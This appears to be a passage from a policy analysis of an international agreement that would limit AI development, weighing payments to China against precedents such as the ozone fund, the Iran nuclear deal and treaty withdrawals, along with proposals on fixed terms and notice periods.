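Ozone donors often paid late, but they kept the fund going for 35 years. Their recent record is less encouraging. Congress has halted American contributions, and carried-over money nearly equals new money in the Ozone Secretariat's figures for 2027–2029. Public pledges of climate aid to developing countries also fell sharply in 2026, according to Carbon Brief.

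The nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer precedent for a payment to a rival. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to the terms at first, then complied less as the sanctions tightened. China would have reason to fear that a new American president or Congress would similarly abandon an AI agreement and stop the payments.

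Donors could reduce this fear by depositing several years of payments with a trustee in advance. The trustee would release each payment once inspectors confirmed that China was complying. This would protect China against donors missing a payment, but not against the United States resuming development.

It also would not settle how long the payments should last. No country has left the ozone treaty, although any country may leave after four years by giving a year's notice. Countries have left agreements that limited their power more directly. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

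Finke compares several ways of deciding when to relax limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to check but may come before anyone has made the technology safe. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide. A long period without accidents is only weak evidence of safety, because the limits may have prevented them. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

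Finke recommends a fixed initial term of five years. If governments had not agreed by then on conditions for raising the ceiling on training, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. The ozone agreements began with research and added limits later, but Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so he would impose the limits first and settle the conditions for relaxing them later.

A payment scheme would complicate this decision. A country paid for as long as the limits lasted would have a reason to argue that AI was still too dangerous, and donors would have a reason to declare it safe. The fixed term would help donors budget, but companies that expected the limits to end could stockpile chips in the final year.

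Finke also recommends letting members leave with four months' notice, mainly so that they can respond quickly if a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have notice periods that short or shorter. But China could collect a large payment at the start of the year and be free of the limits by May. Donors would therefore have to pay in small instalments after each period of compliance, unlike in the first stage of China's HCFC plan, which provided 59 per cent of the money before the first limit took effect.

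Gan's baseline agreement would also hold for less than a third of Finke's five-year term. The two papers start from different assumptions, and Gan considers pauses of only three years in his main example. Still, growing computing power would make a five-year agreement steadily harder to enforce, so to last that long it would probably need to limit the total number of chips as well as their use.
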